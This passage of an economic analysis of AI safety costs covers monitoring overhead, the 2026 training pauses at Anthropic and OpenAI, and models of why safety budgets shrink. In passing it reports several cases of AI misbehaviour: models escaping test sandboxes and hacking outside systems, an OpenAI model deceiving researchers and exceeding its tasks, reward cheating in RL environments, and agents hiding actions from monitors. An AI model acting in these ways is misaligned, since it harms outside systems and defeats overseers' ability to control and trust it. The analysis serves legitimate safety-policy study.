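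The tax adds to compute costs if the developer makes up for the lost performance by, for example, letting the model reason for longer. Suppose a task takes $1 of compute and a monitor adds 10%. If the developer leaves the reasoning alone and the model then needs 20% more of it to do equally well, the task costs $1.20 and the monitor $0.12. The tax is then 20 cents per task, which is more than the monitor costs, and it would not appear as a separate item on an invoice.

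A developer that didn't pay the tax would spend $1.10 per task instead of $1.32. It would still have a monitor, but the monitor might report fewer problems because the agents had learned to hide them.

### Agent monitoring

Soni's figures imply that Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents blocked roughly 21,000 of the billion or so decisions it screened in August 2026. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each block, the work would take about 3,500 hours a month, enough for 22 full-time reviewers. Both the ten minutes and the human review of every block are assumptions.

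At $100 an hour, those reviewers would cost $350,000 a month. Screening probably costs more. Screening a billion decisions would cost $1 million if the monitor reads 1,000 tokens per decision at an assumed $1 per million tokens. Review would cost more than screening only if screening one decision cost less than about a thirtieth of a cent.

Anthropic also saves labour by having software do most of the later review. According to Mint, the system that reads records after the agents have acted flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and only about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 would take 417 people working full-time, while reviewing 50 would take one person a little over eight hours. The saving depends on the software picking the right 50.

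Screening also delays the agents. Mint reports that actions usually pass through the monitor within seconds. A one-second delay on each of a billion decisions in a month would add up to about 278,000 hours. If Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents made all of those decisions, the delay would take up a little over 1% of their time.

The loss from stopped work is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic built another classifier for its test environments after Claude models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company as saying that when this classifier flags an escape attempt, it blocks the action, "ends the task, and alerts a human". A false alarm there takes up a person's attention and loses the rest of the task.

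Ending the task makes sense when an agent tries to escape, but it could be expensive as a general rule for agents at work. Suppose half of the 21,000 monthly blocks were mistaken. If each wrongly blocked agent tried another approach at a cost of $1, the mistakes would cost about $10,500 a month. If each mistake instead ended a task on which $200 had already been spent, the total would be $2.1 million a month, twice the cost of the screening.

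### The same checks at two companies

Because some costs are fixed and others grow, the most expensive check at a small company may be one of the cheapest at a large one. Suppose two hypothetical companies each release four models a year. For every model, each company spends $75,000 to run and grade the eight-hour tasks and pays for 1,736 hours of red-teaming at $100 an hour. Both also monitor their agents at the prices assumed above, with a person reviewing every block. This example leaves out the cost of stopped work.

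| Yearly cost | A million agent decisions a month | A billion agent decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red-teaming | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Screening agents' decisions | $12,000 | $12m |
| Reviewing blocks | about $4,200 | about $4.2m |

The smaller company would save almost nothing by weakening its monitor, so if it needed to cut costs, it would look for savings in its evaluations and red-teaming. The larger company could drop all of its pre-release testing and reduce the bill by only about 6%, so its managers would have much more reason to weaken the monitor.

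They might be able to do that without losing protection. If a nearly free probe could clear most decisions and send only 5.5% to the full monitor, as in Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers, screening would fall from $12 million to about $660,000, and human review would become the largest cost. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on conversations about weapons, though, so engineers would first have to test whether a probe could detect an agent doing something it shouldn't.

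## What other work do safety checks displace?

Two safety checks that cost the same can displace very different amounts of other work, depending on how busy the company's chips and staff are when each check runs.

### Busy chips and busy people

The shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, puts a number on this. Most checks use both chips and people, so the value of the work they displace is roughly

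D = p·c + q·h

where c is the number of chip-hours the check uses, h is the hours of expert time, and p and q are the shadow prices of a chip-hour and an expert-hour.

Suppose an evaluation takes 5,000 chip-hours at $3 each and 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, so the company pays $17,000 for it. Suppose also that an extra chip-hour is worth $10 when the chips are fully booked, and that an extra expert-hour is worth $2,000 when a product launch is waiting for the expert's approval. With these invented amounts, the value of the displaced work is:

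| | Experts have spare time | Experts are fully booked |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips are idle** | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Chips are fully booked** | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The accounts would show $17,000 in all four cases.

The leading companies' chips are probably busy most of the time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that compute is in tight supply and that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and it names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Small evaluations can still run on idle chips, but a test that needs hundreds of chips for a week can't, and a test that must finish before a launch can't wait for chips to become free.

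A shadow price also applies only to small changes in the amount of compute. A manager who has to give up 5,000 chip-hours will drop the least promising experiment, but one who has to give up half the research chips will have to drop some good experiments too, so the research lost per chip will be more valuable.

### How far behind would a bigger safety share put a company?

Suppose a company doubles safety's share of its research compute from 6%, the share Anthropic measured in July, to 12%. If the total is fixed, everything else falls from 94% to 88%. But if the total is growing fourfold a year, the other research soon gets back to the amount of compute it would have had. The wait in years, t, comes from

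88 × 4^t = 94, so t = ln(94/88) / ln 4 ≈ 0.048

which is about 17 days. If safety's share then stays at 12%, the company stays 17 days behind where it would have been, but it doesn't fall further behind each year.

The fourfold growth is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's total computing power up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, but threefold at OpenAI. Threefold growth would make the lag 22 days. None of these figures is for research compute alone. The closest is the estimate that Anthropic's costs for training, research and internal use grew 4.9-fold in a year, which would make the lag 15 days.

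The lag would be much longer if growth slowed sharply. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could use up most of the world's spare AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast chipmakers and data centres expand. At 50% growth a year, the lag would be 59 days. With no growth, it would increase by 23 days every year, because the company would do about 6% less research each year than it otherwise would.

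The calculation also assumes that only compute drives progress. That can't be quite right, since, as Epoch AI points out, companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. If half of a company's progress came from something the cut didn't affect, such as better ideas, the lag would be about nine days instead of 17. The calculation doesn't require progress to be proportional to compute. If extra compute brought only small improvements, the cut would do less damage, but the company would also be advancing more slowly, so the lag would still be 17 days.

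It also matters whether progress depends on a company's current compute or on all the compute it has ever used. If it depends on the total, a change made today takes time to have an effect. After the first year, the lag would be about 13 days, and it would later approach 17 days.

The lag could be longer than 17 days. A large training run needs its chips at the same time, so losing a few of them could postpone the whole run. Where AI systems do some of the research, as they do at Anthropic, delaying a model also delays its help with building the next one. But managers would presumably cut their weakest experiments first, which could shorten the lag, so I don't treat 17 days as a forecast.

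It is better read as a sign that doubling safety's share would cause a delay of weeks rather than years. The same formula gives a delay of about ten months for the cut in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosures, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI put off in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began moving staff in early April because its security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria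 before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers these moves alongside the pauses that followed Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The moves came more than three months before that disclosure, so they were not a response to it.

If the 150 engineers were away for three months, they gave up a combined 37.5 years of product work. At a hypothetical $400,000 per engineer per year, that is $15 million in pay. The features they didn't build may have been worth much more. Some of the loss shouldn't be attributed to safety, because reliability work also keeps the product running for customers.

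Anthropic interrupted its training as well. In April it froze changes to its RL environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. After the July disclosure it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the pause was to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (the sealed systems in which models run). By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review or a better classifier.

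OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

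The pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and OpenAI later wrote that it "did not halt all research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August while holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A delay hurts a company more if its rivals don't delay too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that the pause could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules as both were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September.

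OpenAI paused again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. RL training and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Around the same time, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI still released a cheaper model from the same generation that month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After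 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release of the next Astra, GPT-6.2, to 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and they may have got a better model as a result.

The pauses ended, but OpenAI's expanded monitoring continues. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it covers. If monitored use and the monitors together took up half of a company's research compute, the monitors alone would take about 8% of its research compute. Under the assumptions of the 17-day example, adding the monitors would put the company about 23 days behind.

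### When safety work displaces other safety work

Some of the work the companies put off was itself safety work. After the July disclosure, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly halted internal ones, while it repaired its controls. The halt was reasonable because the evaluations had caused the incidents, but until they resumed, the company was learning less about what its new models could do. Both kinds were running again by 31 August.

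Security work probably delayed some safety work at OpenAI too. In August OpenAI wrote that many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment jobs would move first. That order protects safety work, but it also implies that some safety work was paused.

Paperwork can displace research in the same way. The Anthropic risk report that Axios mentions is 186 pages long. If each page took three hours to research, write and check, which is only a guess, the report took 558 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's time. If that person would otherwise have been designing evaluations, the report displaced 14 weeks of that work. The time wouldn't all be wasted, because people often find gaps in their evidence when they write it down. The loss would be greatest where experts spend their time reformatting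 results they already understand.

### Reviewers as a bottleneck

A company with enough money can rent more chips, but training more people to judge whether a model's behaviour is dangerous takes time. The wait for a review also rises sharply as reviewers approach a full workload. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is r/(1 − r) times the length of a review, where r is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. With one-hour reviews, the wait is one hour if the reviewer is busy half the time, four hours at 80% and 19 hours at 95%. A new safety review that takes up another 15% of the reviewer's time would therefore add less than an hour to the wait if the reviewer was already busy half the time, but 15 hours if the reviewer was already busy 80% of the time.

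The best evidence on what happens to overloaded reviewers comes from ordinary software development. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

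Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

People at the company were still reviewing more code than before. If the total number of changes at the start is set to 1, the total rose to 3.1, and the number reviewed by a person rose from 0.89 to about 2.1 (68 per cent of 3.1). But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99. Careful review seems to have been the hardest part to expand. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

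The company mostly let product work displace human review. Keeping its old standard of review would have displaced a great deal of product work, because code would have had to wait for reviewers. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers.

It isn't clear that the company lost much by this. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or perhaps many of the human reviews had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents and slow damage to the code, so the results rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company, where developers chose when to start using AI.

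Anthropic has had a similar backlog, although judging an AI model's behaviour is harder than reviewing a routine code change, and a mistake could matter far more. By spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on every environment that the software flagged. The April freeze stopped new work from arriving while staff rebuilt the review process. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, though it doesn't say whether they were overworked.

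### Gross and net displacement

The figures so far measure gross displacement, which counts only the work that checks displace. Net displacement subtracts the work and revenue that checks save. Defenders of safety spending argue that net displacement is much smaller and could even be negative.

Safety checks save some work by finding defects early. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the RL environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Training on a broken task wastes compute, so some of this work would have been worth doing even for a company that cared only about capability. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of cheating. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it hadn't detected cheating until late in training, when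 there was much more work to lose.

OpenAI's September pause also turned up defects. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. In a separate review, METR and the research group Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research haven't verified this.

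The argument that checks win customers has less direct evidence, though it is plausible because some safety problems are also product problems. OpenAI told Bloomberg that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what it had done, and few businesses would want an agent with those faults. But checks can also annoy customers. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitors may sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work.

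Some of the benefit also goes to competitors. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that prevents such an incident saves its rivals money too, so the net cost of its safety checks looks higher to the company than it is for the industry.

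The largest saving might come from avoiding stoppages. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented it. If so, extending those safeguards to its research systems could have avoided a two-week pause. But this is OpenAI's judgment of its own failure, made in hindsight, when it is easier to see which safeguard was needed.

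Anthropic makes the related claim that its quality control probably prevented worse incidents than the ones it had. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that some filtering is worthwhile, but we can learn little from it about the value of slightly more filtering, because no company would choose to train only on its worst environments.

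By a rough calculation, moving another 6% of a year's research compute to safety displaces the equivalent of 22 days of other research, so the extra safety work would have to prevent that much stoppage to make up the lost time. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, but other research continued during at least the first. If the pauses stopped half of the company's research on average, it lost the equivalent of 12 or 13 days. Preventing both pauses would then have recovered a little over half of the research time displaced by the extra safety work. Defects found, customers kept or harm avoided outside the company would have had to make up for the rest.

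## Why might safety budgets shrink when money is tight?

When money is tight, a company can cut safety spending even if nobody is careless, because each dollar has become more valuable elsewhere. A small model of one company gives an idea of how large the cut might be and how much it would raise the company's risk. The model leaves out pay, promotion, working habits and competitors, which can also weaken safety checks.

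### A company that weighs cost against risk

Suppose a company spends s million dollars a year on safety checks. With no checks at all, it would have a probability p of a serious accident that year, and an accident would cost it L. Each extra million lowers the probability by the same proportion, so after spending s the probability is p·e^(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works. The company picks the s that makes its total cost as small as possible:

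(1 + λ)s + p·e^(−ks)·L

Here λ is the extra value of a dollar when cash is scarce, so the shadow price of a dollar is 1 + λ. If the company can borrow freely, λ is zero. If a dollar spent on safety displaces work worth two dollars, λ is 1.

The company should keep spending until the last million saves exactly what it costs. One more million costs 1 + λ and lowers the expected loss by kpL·e^(−ks). Setting the two equal and solving for s gives

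s* = ln(kpL / (1 + λ)) / k

If kpL is no more than 1 + λ, even the first dollar doesn't save more than it costs, and the company spends nothing.

The table uses invented values of p = 10% and k = 0.05 per $1 million, so each million removes about 5% of the remaining risk.

| Situation | Loss the company bears (L) | λ | Safety spending | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash is plentiful | $1,000m | 0 | $32m | 2% |
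| Cash is scarce | $1,000m | 1 | $18m | 4% |
| Company bears half the loss | $500m | 0 | $18m | 4% |
| Half the loss, and cash is scarce | $500m | 1 | $4m | 8% |
| Company bears a fifth of the loss | $200m | 0 | $0 | 10% |

When cash becomes scarce, the company in the first row saves about $14 million and takes on another $20 million of expected loss. That would normally not be worth it, but at λ = 1 the company values the $14 million at $28 million, so the cut makes sense from its own point of view.

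As long as the company spends something on safety, its remaining accident risk is (1 + λ)/(kL). Doubling the value of cash therefore doubles the risk, however large L is. It also cuts the safety budget by the same dollar amount, ln 2/k or about $14 million, unless the budget was already smaller than that. This cut is 18% of the safety budget for a company with $10 billion at stake and 43% for one with $1 billion at stake. A company with $300 million at stake stops spending on safety altogether.

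The initial danger, p, doesn't appear in the formula for the final risk. A company that is short of cash may also release fewer models. If that halved p, to 5%, safety spending would fall from $32 million to $18 million even at λ = 0, but the accident risk would stay at 2%. An outsider who saw only the two budgets couldn't tell whether the risk had doubled or stayed the same.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb built a similar model for computer security. They found that a company should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on protecting information, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both taught. Active Cyber (2026) gives the usual ceiling as about 37%. The formula above has the same ceiling (exactly 1/e) when cash is plentiful, and the $32 million in the first row falls below it, at 32% of a $100 million expected loss. At λ = 1 the ceiling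 halves to about 18%. The ceiling depends on each extra million reducing the risk a little less than the one before. If a single $90 million check removed the whole risk and anything cheaper did nothing, the company should pay the $90 million.

A company that is short of chips can also have a high λ, even while its revenue is soaring. In the earlier example of chips that cost $3 an hour but could earn $10, λ is about 2.3. If the company in the first row spent its entire safety budget on those chips, it would cut that budget to $8 million.

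### Who pays for the accident, and when

L includes only the company's own losses. In the last row, an accident might do $1 billion of harm, but the company would bear only $200 million of it and so wouldn't spend anything on prevention. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. If the company had to bear all the harm, spending and expected harm would total only $52 million.

One reason for such a gap is that a company may not have enough money to pay what a court says it owes (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). A cash squeeze can widen the gap if it also lowers the company's value, as in the fourth row. For the biggest AI companies this matters mainly in a catastrophe, since $1 billion is less than two weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The same amount is about three times MiniMax's total spending in nine months of 2025, so a smaller developer could be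 unable to pay damages after a much more ordinary accident.

This result also depends on the model's assumption that the company pays for checks now, while cash is scarce, and for any accident later, when cash is no longer scarce. If the accident would also hit during the squeeze, its cost has to be multiplied by 1 + λ too, so the factor cancels out and the company still spends $32 million. A start-up that needs to raise money in three months might therefore be unusually careful until then, unless it expects to fail anyway and has little left to lose.

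Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. Suppose the law requires the company to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer inspects the company's safety checks and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. The premium is $20 million if the company spends $32 million on safety and $40 million if it spends $18 million. Cutting safety spending would save $14 million but add $20 million to the premium that same year, so the company has no reason to make the cut, however scarce cash is.

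This works only if the insurer can see the checks. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken them when insurers can't. With a flat premium and full cover, the company in the example would have no financial reason to run any checks. Shavell also warns that the requirement may keep firms with few assets out of the market, including some that ought to be in it.

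Customers who can observe safety have much the same effect as an inspecting insurer, because they can leave as soon as the checks get worse. But most customers of an AI company can observe little. They notice a refused request or a slow answer, but can't tell whether testers spent two days or two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour. They may therefore punish a company for the refusals and delays its checks cause, and give it no credit for the benefits.

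Leaders who care about safety for its own sake will also spend more, whether or not cash is scarce. If the company bears $200 million of the loss and its leaders give half weight to the other $800 million, they act as though L were $600 million and spend $22 million. They would still cut that to about $8 million if cash became scarce enough that λ = 1.

The budget also depends on the company's estimate of p, the risk without checks. A company that thinks this risk is 1%, when it is really 10%, will spend nothing even with $1 billion at stake. After a few incidents, it could correct its estimate and raise the budget to $32 million.

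### Measured work crowds out unmeasured work

The model represents the company as one person with one aim. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, instead consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores in basic skills, which gives them a reason to spend less time on creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

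In the simplest version of the model, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, and people will work a certain number of hours for a flat wage. They don't mind how those hours are divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. But if the employer adds even a tiny bonus for the measured task, an hour on it pays better than an hour on anything else, and employees spend all their hours on it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer's best choice is to pay no bonus.

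A tester at an AI company who gets a bonus for each evaluation finished on time must choose between finishing more evaluations and making each one thorough. Twenty shallow evaluations will earn the tester more than five thorough ones, and nobody can easily measure how hard the tester looked for behaviour that the model was hiding. The testing budget will look the same either way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on the two tasks competing for the same attention. When doing one task makes the other easier, the case for a bonus gets stronger instead. For example, detailed logs of what AI agents do help engineers fix product faults and help a monitor catch misbehaviour, so paying engineers for fixed faults could also improve safety.

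Where the tasks do compete, an employer can pay a flat wage, restrict the competing work, or split the jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom say fast-food chains fit their theory. A franchise owner keeps at least 90% of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They attribute the difference to the owner's stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which a manager on a sales bonus might neglect. Other explanations are possible, and running a restaurant differs greatly from testing AI.

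This argument doesn't depend on a shortage of money, so on its own it predicts shallow safety work in good years as well as bad ones. It can explain a decline when money is tight only if we also assume that managers respond to the shortage by tying pay and promotion more closely to launches, sales or costs, as many probably would.

### Prevention earns no credit

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark an engineer at a car company made to them. They studied more than a dozen attempts to improve how organisations worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built a model of why so many failed.

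In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and how much they get done per hour, which the model calls capability. Capability grows slowly when people spend time on training, maintenance and improvement, and declines when they don't. Someone who skips maintenance therefore gets more done at first. The damage comes later, when few people connect it with the skipped maintenance.

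Suppose a testing team has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them repairing and updating its evaluations. In the other 80 hours it completes 80 tests. Its manager cancels the upkeep, and the team completes 100 tests in the first week. If outdated evaluations then reduce the number of usable tests by 3% a week, the team's weekly output stays above the old rate for eight weeks, and its running total stays ahead of the old pace for 16. A manager who looks at the total after a 13-week quarter will see a gain of about 5%, although the team is by then completing only 69 usable tests a week.

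Managers may also draw the wrong conclusion when pressure raises output. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who pressures workers and gets the equivalent of six extra hours a week from each. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks, and the other four come from skipped training and improvement work, which the manager doesn't see. The manager concludes that people were slacking and that pressure works, and applies more pressure when output falls again. The mistake is harder to spot when workers hide their shortcuts.

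Prevention is even harder to credit when accidents are rare. In the one-company model, about 82% of companies with a 2% yearly risk of an accident would have none in ten years, but so would about 66% of companies with a 4% risk. A manager who doubled the risk could therefore easily go ten years without an accident.

Safety budgets shrink this way only when the harm comes some time after the cut and managers can see output more easily than upkeep. Frequent small incidents make this less likely because people can count them. If there were 50 near misses for every serious accident, the safer company would have about one near miss a year and the riskier one about two, and a few years of records would start to show the difference. It also helps if managers expect things to get worse before they get better. At a BP refinery in Ohio, a training game had prepared managers for this, and they stuck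 with a new maintenance programme even though costs rose 30% in its first six months.

### Drift without a decision

Safety can get worse even if nobody decides to cut anything. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within three limits: the point where the company goes broke, the point where the workload becomes unbearable, and the limit of safe operation. Managers ask for efficiency to stay away from the first, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second. Both pressures push work towards the limit of safe operation. People try small variations in how they work, keep the ones that save money or effort, and gradually use up the safety margin.

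Several layers of protection can hide a gradual decline in safety, because when one layer weakens, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Suppose an evaluation, a runtime monitor and a human reviewer each independently miss 10% of dangerous behaviour. Together they miss one case in a thousand. If the team responsible for each check relaxes a little and its miss rate rises to 20%, the three together miss eight in a thousand. Each team has only doubled its own miss rate, perhaps partly because it trusted the other two.

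Rasmussen argues that several famous industrial disasters came about in this way and that no single mistake explains them. Hindsight may bias this argument, because investigators can nearly always find decisions that saved money after an accident, but they rarely look for the same decisions at companies that had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. Because the simulation is built on Rasmussen's ideas, it shows that they are consistent with each other, but not that real companies behave this way.

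Drift depends on steady pressure and on people who cannot see how close they are to the limit. Rasmussen thinks the most promising remedy is to make the limit visible and give people practice in working near it. An AI company might do this by planting known bad behaviour in its records every week and telling each team how much of it went undetected. He is less hopeful about safety campaigns, which help only while they continue. A wider safety margin may not help much either, because people adapt to it and use it up.

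Leaders who value safety can resist pressure to cut safety budgets, but they have to do so in every budget round. A liability law wouldn't necessarily help, because nobody in an organisation that is gradually becoming less safe is assessing the whole risk.

### Races with other companies

A company that worries about a rival may cut safety checks to save time, even when it has plenty of money. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins the race, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Each team's enmity, e, is how much it minds losing, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to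 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, all the teams choose the same safety level, q. A team that lowers q by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth qe to it. In return it accepts an extra ε chance of disaster if it wins, and it has a 1/n chance of winning. The two effects balance when

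qe/µ = 1/n, so q = µ/(en)

or q = 1 if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams become completely safe, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. If every team's skill is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This counts against proposals that companies should publish how capable their unreleased models are, but not against publishing what they spend on safety, which is a different kind of information.

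Tan argues that the threat of a disaster, however large, wouldn't stop two rivals from racing if it would hurt both equally. Suppose an AI system costs $10 billion to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth $60 billion to the company that deploys it first and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster that costs each company $100 billion. The first to deploy can expect to lose $30 billion (half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10), and the other can expect to lose $50 billion. Each would therefore rather go first than let the other do so, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster cost each company $1 trillion, the expected losses would be $480 billion and $500 billion, so going first would still be better by $20 billion.

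The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision only because each company assumes that its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If holding back would persuade the rival to hold back too, or to take longer over its checks, the size would matter again. Tan suggests sharing the prize or making the company that causes a disaster liable for it. In this example, if the second company got more than a third of the $60 billion, each would prefer to let the other go first. A liability of more than $40 billion that fell only on the company responsible would have the same effect, provided that the company could pay it and the courts still worked after the disaster.

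Leaders who value safety may make a race worse, because the more they fear a disaster, the more they want to deploy before a rival they consider less safe. Suppose a company thinks its own system would have a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, this difference raises the company's benefit from going first from $20 billion to $30 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the benefit rises to $120 billion.

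Tan also expects the race to continue after smaller disasters, because the prize would still be there. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training after the incidents of July 2026, so incidents can at least slow companies down for a few weeks. But neither company thought it was giving up the whole prize by pausing, so the pauses are a weak test of Tan's prediction.

Both race models rest on the assumption that weaker checks save a useful amount of time. By the earlier estimate, doubling safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12% delays a company by about 17 days. That delay would hardly matter to a company with a six-month lead, but it could decide which of two launches planned for the same month comes first.

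### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce cash or chips | Safety spending falls in a shortage and recovers afterwards, with the deepest proportional cuts where the company bears least of the loss | Cuts are just as common when cash and chips are plentiful |
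| Unmeasured work | After a company ties more pay to launches or counted output, it completes as many checks but each is shallower | Checks stay thorough after the change in pay |
| No credit for prevention | Upkeep shrinks after long quiet periods, output rises for a while, and spending returns after an incident | Upkeep holds steady through years without incidents |
| Drift | Several teams relax their checks a little at a time, and nobody can name a decision to cut | One budget decision accounts for most of the change |
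| Race | Checks get shorter when a rival comes close, even at a company with plenty of cash | Companies keep their checks as long as before when a rival is about to overtake them |

Studying companies with plenty of money and a close rival would help researchers separate the effects of scarcity and racing, since only racing would explain weaker safety checks there. At companies with little money and no close rival, only scarcity would explain them. Among AI companies, the first kind is easier to find, but these companies are also short of chips, so scarcity could still explain weaker checks. Researchers would need to know what a company was short of when it ran the checks, and whether the time allowed for testing changed when the shortage ended or when the rival released its model.

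## What happened to safety in other industries when money was tight?

Airlines, factories and power stations have kept accident records for decades, so researchers can check whether safety got worse when money was short. It mostly did, by modest amounts, but American nuclear plants were at least as safe after profit-seeking companies bought them as before. None of this research measures safety budgets directly. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) explain in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so researchers infer changes in that spending by comparing finances with accidents.

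### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. In her model, the number of accidents an airline can expect in a year is

D · e^(βm + other factors)

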